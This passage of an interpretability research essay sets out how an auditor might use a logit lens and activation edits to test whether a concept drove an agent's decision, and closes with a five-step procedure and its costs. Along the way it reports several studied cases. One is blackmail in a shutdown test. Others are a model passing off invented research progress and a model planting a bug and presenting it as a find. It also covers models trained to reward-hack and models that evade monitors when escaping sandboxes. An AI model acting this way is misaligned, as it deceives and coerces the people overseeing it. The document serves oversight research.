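Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simple language task, where the model has to match a verb to its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four separately trained models. The fourth apparently depended less on that connection, so an auditor can't assume that a retrained model works the same way. Both tasks require the model to retrieve a single item. The gap between the quantities that can be decoded from a model and those it uses could be smaller when it has to combine several items.

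### One readable concept in four tasks

Whether a model uses a readable concept can also depend on the task, as with the swap of "Spanish" for "French" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The full experiment used eight passages and four kinds of task. These are the results for one Spanish passage:

| Kind of task | Question | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
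|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Which language is this? | Spanish | French |
| Inference | A famous author in this language? | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Inference | The word for "hello"? | Hola | Bonjour |
| Inference | The currency before the euro? | Peseta | Franc |
| Continuation | Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detection | Does the passage switch languages? (It contains one French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

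Across the eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all four kinds of task. The swap changed nearly every answer in the report and inference tasks but had little effect on the continuation and detection tasks. An auditor who saw only the readings could not have told which tasks depended on the concept.

For the server agent, this means a successful edit in one setting doesn't show that the agent uses the edited information in another. Swapping "temporary" for "customer" may change how the agent describes the folder without changing whether it deletes the folder, so the test has to measure the action the auditor wants to explain.

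A word can also be readable because the model is avoiding it. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than with no instruction at all. An agent might therefore show "delete" only because it was told never to delete customer files. In another experiment, the same researchers forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to begin its response with an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the forced option.

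A word's absence from the lens reading is also poor evidence that the model didn't use the concept earlier. As a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the lens's top 25 at any given point, even counting every middle layer. Earlier words dropped out, and when a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. If the model classified the folder at step 12, an auditor who reads the lens only at step 30 may find no trace of the classification, even though it led to the deletion.

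### Auditing with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a test in which Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of the shutdown. But the model never attempted blackmail in 180 unedited runs on six versions of the test, so these words did not predict its action. They might reflect an option that the model rejected, or just a good understanding of the emails.

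"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared in the lens. To find out whether recognising the test affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words throughout the middle layers, at every token position. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is evidence for all three premises, because the researchers read a concept, edited it and found a change in a later action.

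The edit may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote. Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write "fictional", and a model that hasn't written that a situation is a test will continue from different reasoning. An experiment could separate the two effects by leaving the activations alone, preventing the model from writing those words, and counting the attempts again. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would show how much of the change comes from general damage to the model.

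The researchers also read several other transcripts without editing them. In one, an automated tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and described invented research progress instead. In the middle of the false results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it, which is not obvious from the transcript. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. These readings give an investigator a good hypothesis, but they don't show whether the model would have acted differently without those concepts.

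Some readings describe a model in general more than its current decision. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained first on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then on programming tasks where it learned to cheat. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens as the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, including one for a credit-card number checker with no test to cheat on. The signal was already substantial after training on the documents alone. In a second model, trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared even on prompts unrelated to those flaws, but neither word appeared in a comparison model. Such signals can help an auditor decide which model to investigate, but they are poor evidence about any single action because they also appear when the model does nothing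 wrong.

A second readout can guard against errors specific to the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues used both the lens and natural language autoencoders to detect whether a model recognised a test, the two methods agreed to a useful extent. However, both translate activations into words, so they may make some of the same mistakes, and neither provides ground truth for checking the other.

They also gave the lens to an automated auditor, a language model that investigates transcripts. The auditor did somewhat better with the lens than with features from sparse autoencoders. In some kinds of case it did about as well with the lens as with natural language autoencoders, but it was much worse at noticing reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. Single words may be too ambiguous for some of these cases, since "reward" can mean many things. The comparison may also favour natural language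 autoencoders, because the reference answers depended partly on them.

### Is it safer to read than to edit?

An error in a lens direction probably does more harm to an edit than to a reading. Suppose the true direction for "temporary" is c, and the lens direction v is slightly wrong:

v = 0.8c + 0.6e

Here e is an unrelated direction, and c, e and v all have length one. If the activation h contains 5 units of c and none of e, the lens reads h·v = 4. That is 80% of the true amount, which may be enough to put the word at the top of the list. Removing the lens direction from h gives

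h − 4v = 1.8c − 2.4e

More than a third of the concept remains, and the edit has added an unrelated disturbance of 2.4 units. Subtracting 6.25v would remove all of c but increase the disturbance to 3.75 units. So a lens can be accurate enough for finding a concept but too inaccurate for editing it. On this view, the lens is more reliable for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

The reply is that even an accurate reading can't settle the question. Sharma and colleagues argue that the logit lens can show that a variable is readable at some layer, but not that the prediction depends on it. Both arguments hold, and together they suggest using the lens to choose a concept and more than one kind of edit to test it. For example, the auditor could repeat a lens swap using the difference between average activations for "temporary" and "customer", since the errors of the two methods should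 be at least partly different. If only one of the two edits works, the auditor has learned more about the editing methods than about the agent.

### When models write less of their reasoning down

Most current agents write out some of their reasoning, so an auditor can also look for causes in the text. The auditor can read and change values in the written steps without access to the model's activations. However, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that editing the text can make an answer seem to depend on the written steps more than it does, and more capable models may write out fewer steps.

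*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studied two indirect measures of how well an overseer can monitor a model through its written reasoning. These were how well the model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. The study found that base models with lower perplexity (less uncertainty when predicting text) were better at solving problems without written reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved this ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the written reasoning.

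Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They call both measures imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps when allowed to. But lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this source of the problem.

Tests before release show a similar trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), when models were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones also more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. An auditor who loses access to the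 written reasoning therefore can't simply rely on the record of actions instead.

Architecture could also make internal edits harder. draganover (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. In the much smaller looped models that Wang and Reid studied, later loops often undid an edit by restoring the original concept. If large looped models behave the same way, an auditor would have less text to read and would need to repeat each edit in several loops.

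Training may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for reasoning C that is informative about its output Y, as measured by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor during training. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less useful. In models they had not altered this way, it helped text monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the written reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, reasoning can predict an output without causing it, so an auditor would still need to intervene to test for causation.

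### A procedure for auditing one decision

The server agent shows how an auditor could test all three premises for a single decision:

1. Find the step. The auditor restores the run at several points and lets it continue 20 times from each. If the agent deletes the folder in 2 of 20 continuations from just before step 12, and in 18 of 20 from just after it, then something in step 12 largely settled the decision.
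2. Read it. The auditor applies the lens and a second readout at step 12, using a list of words chosen in advance. The same readouts on similar runs in which the agent kept the folder show whether "temporary" is specific to the deletion.
3. Edit it. The auditor swaps "temporary" for "customer" at step 12, then asks a separate copy of the agent what kind of folder it is. If the copy says "customer", the edit has taken effect, at least for naming. The auditor then repeats the edit with averaged activations.
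4. Predict the later action. Before continuing the run, the auditor writes down what should happen at step 30. With "customer", the agent should keep the folder. With "legal", it should move the folder to the archive. Two replacements with different predicted actions are harder to satisfy by accident than one.
5. Run matched controls. These include continuations with no edit, with a swap of two unrelated words of the same size, and with the "customer" swap at a step that concerns another folder. The auditor can also reverse the rule in the instructions, so that the agent should keep temporary files and delete customer files. The edited copies should then delete the folder and the unedited ones should keep it.

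The conclusion depends on the whole pattern of results:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps the folder with "customer" and archives it with "legal", and the controls behave as predicted | The concept at step 12 affected the deletion |
| The agent stops deleting the folder after any edit of that size | The edit disrupted the agent |
| The copy names the new kind of folder, but the agent still deletes it | The concept doesn't control this action, or the agent restored the original value before step 30 |
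| The copy still says "temporary", and the agent still deletes the folder | The edit failed, so the auditor has learned nothing about use |

If the agent names the new kind of folder but still deletes it, the auditor should check whether it inspected the folder again between steps 12 and 30. Repeating the edit after each inspection would test whether the concept still affects what the agent does later. As with repeated steering, a change in behavior would not show that the first edit had lasted.

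Most of the compute goes to the continuations. Running 20 from each of the six restored points makes 120. Two replacement words and two editing methods give four edited conditions, and the controls in step 5 add five, counting the reversed rule with and without the edit. Running 50 continuations in each of these nine conditions adds 450. If each continuation takes 18 steps of 500 tokens, the total is about five million tokens for one decision. The margin of error in each condition would still be as much as 14 percentage points.

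Rare actions require more continuations to detect. With 50, an auditor would have about a 60% chance of never seeing an action that occurs 1% of the time. The auditor must also restore the agent's files, messages and tools for each continuation, which may be impossible if the agent used outside services. Reading and editing activations requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor without that access could only find the step and edit the text.

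Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on single answers and short chains, but none of the experiments described here applies all of it to a long agent run. The blackmail experiment comes closest, but its edit covered every token position, so the result doesn't show that a concept at one chosen step caused the action. The researchers also counted blackmail attempts without predicting a different action for each replacement concept. A useful first trial would plant a known cause at one step of a long run, add a second concept that is readable but doesn't affect the action, and count how often the procedure leads an auditor to mistake the second concept for the cause.
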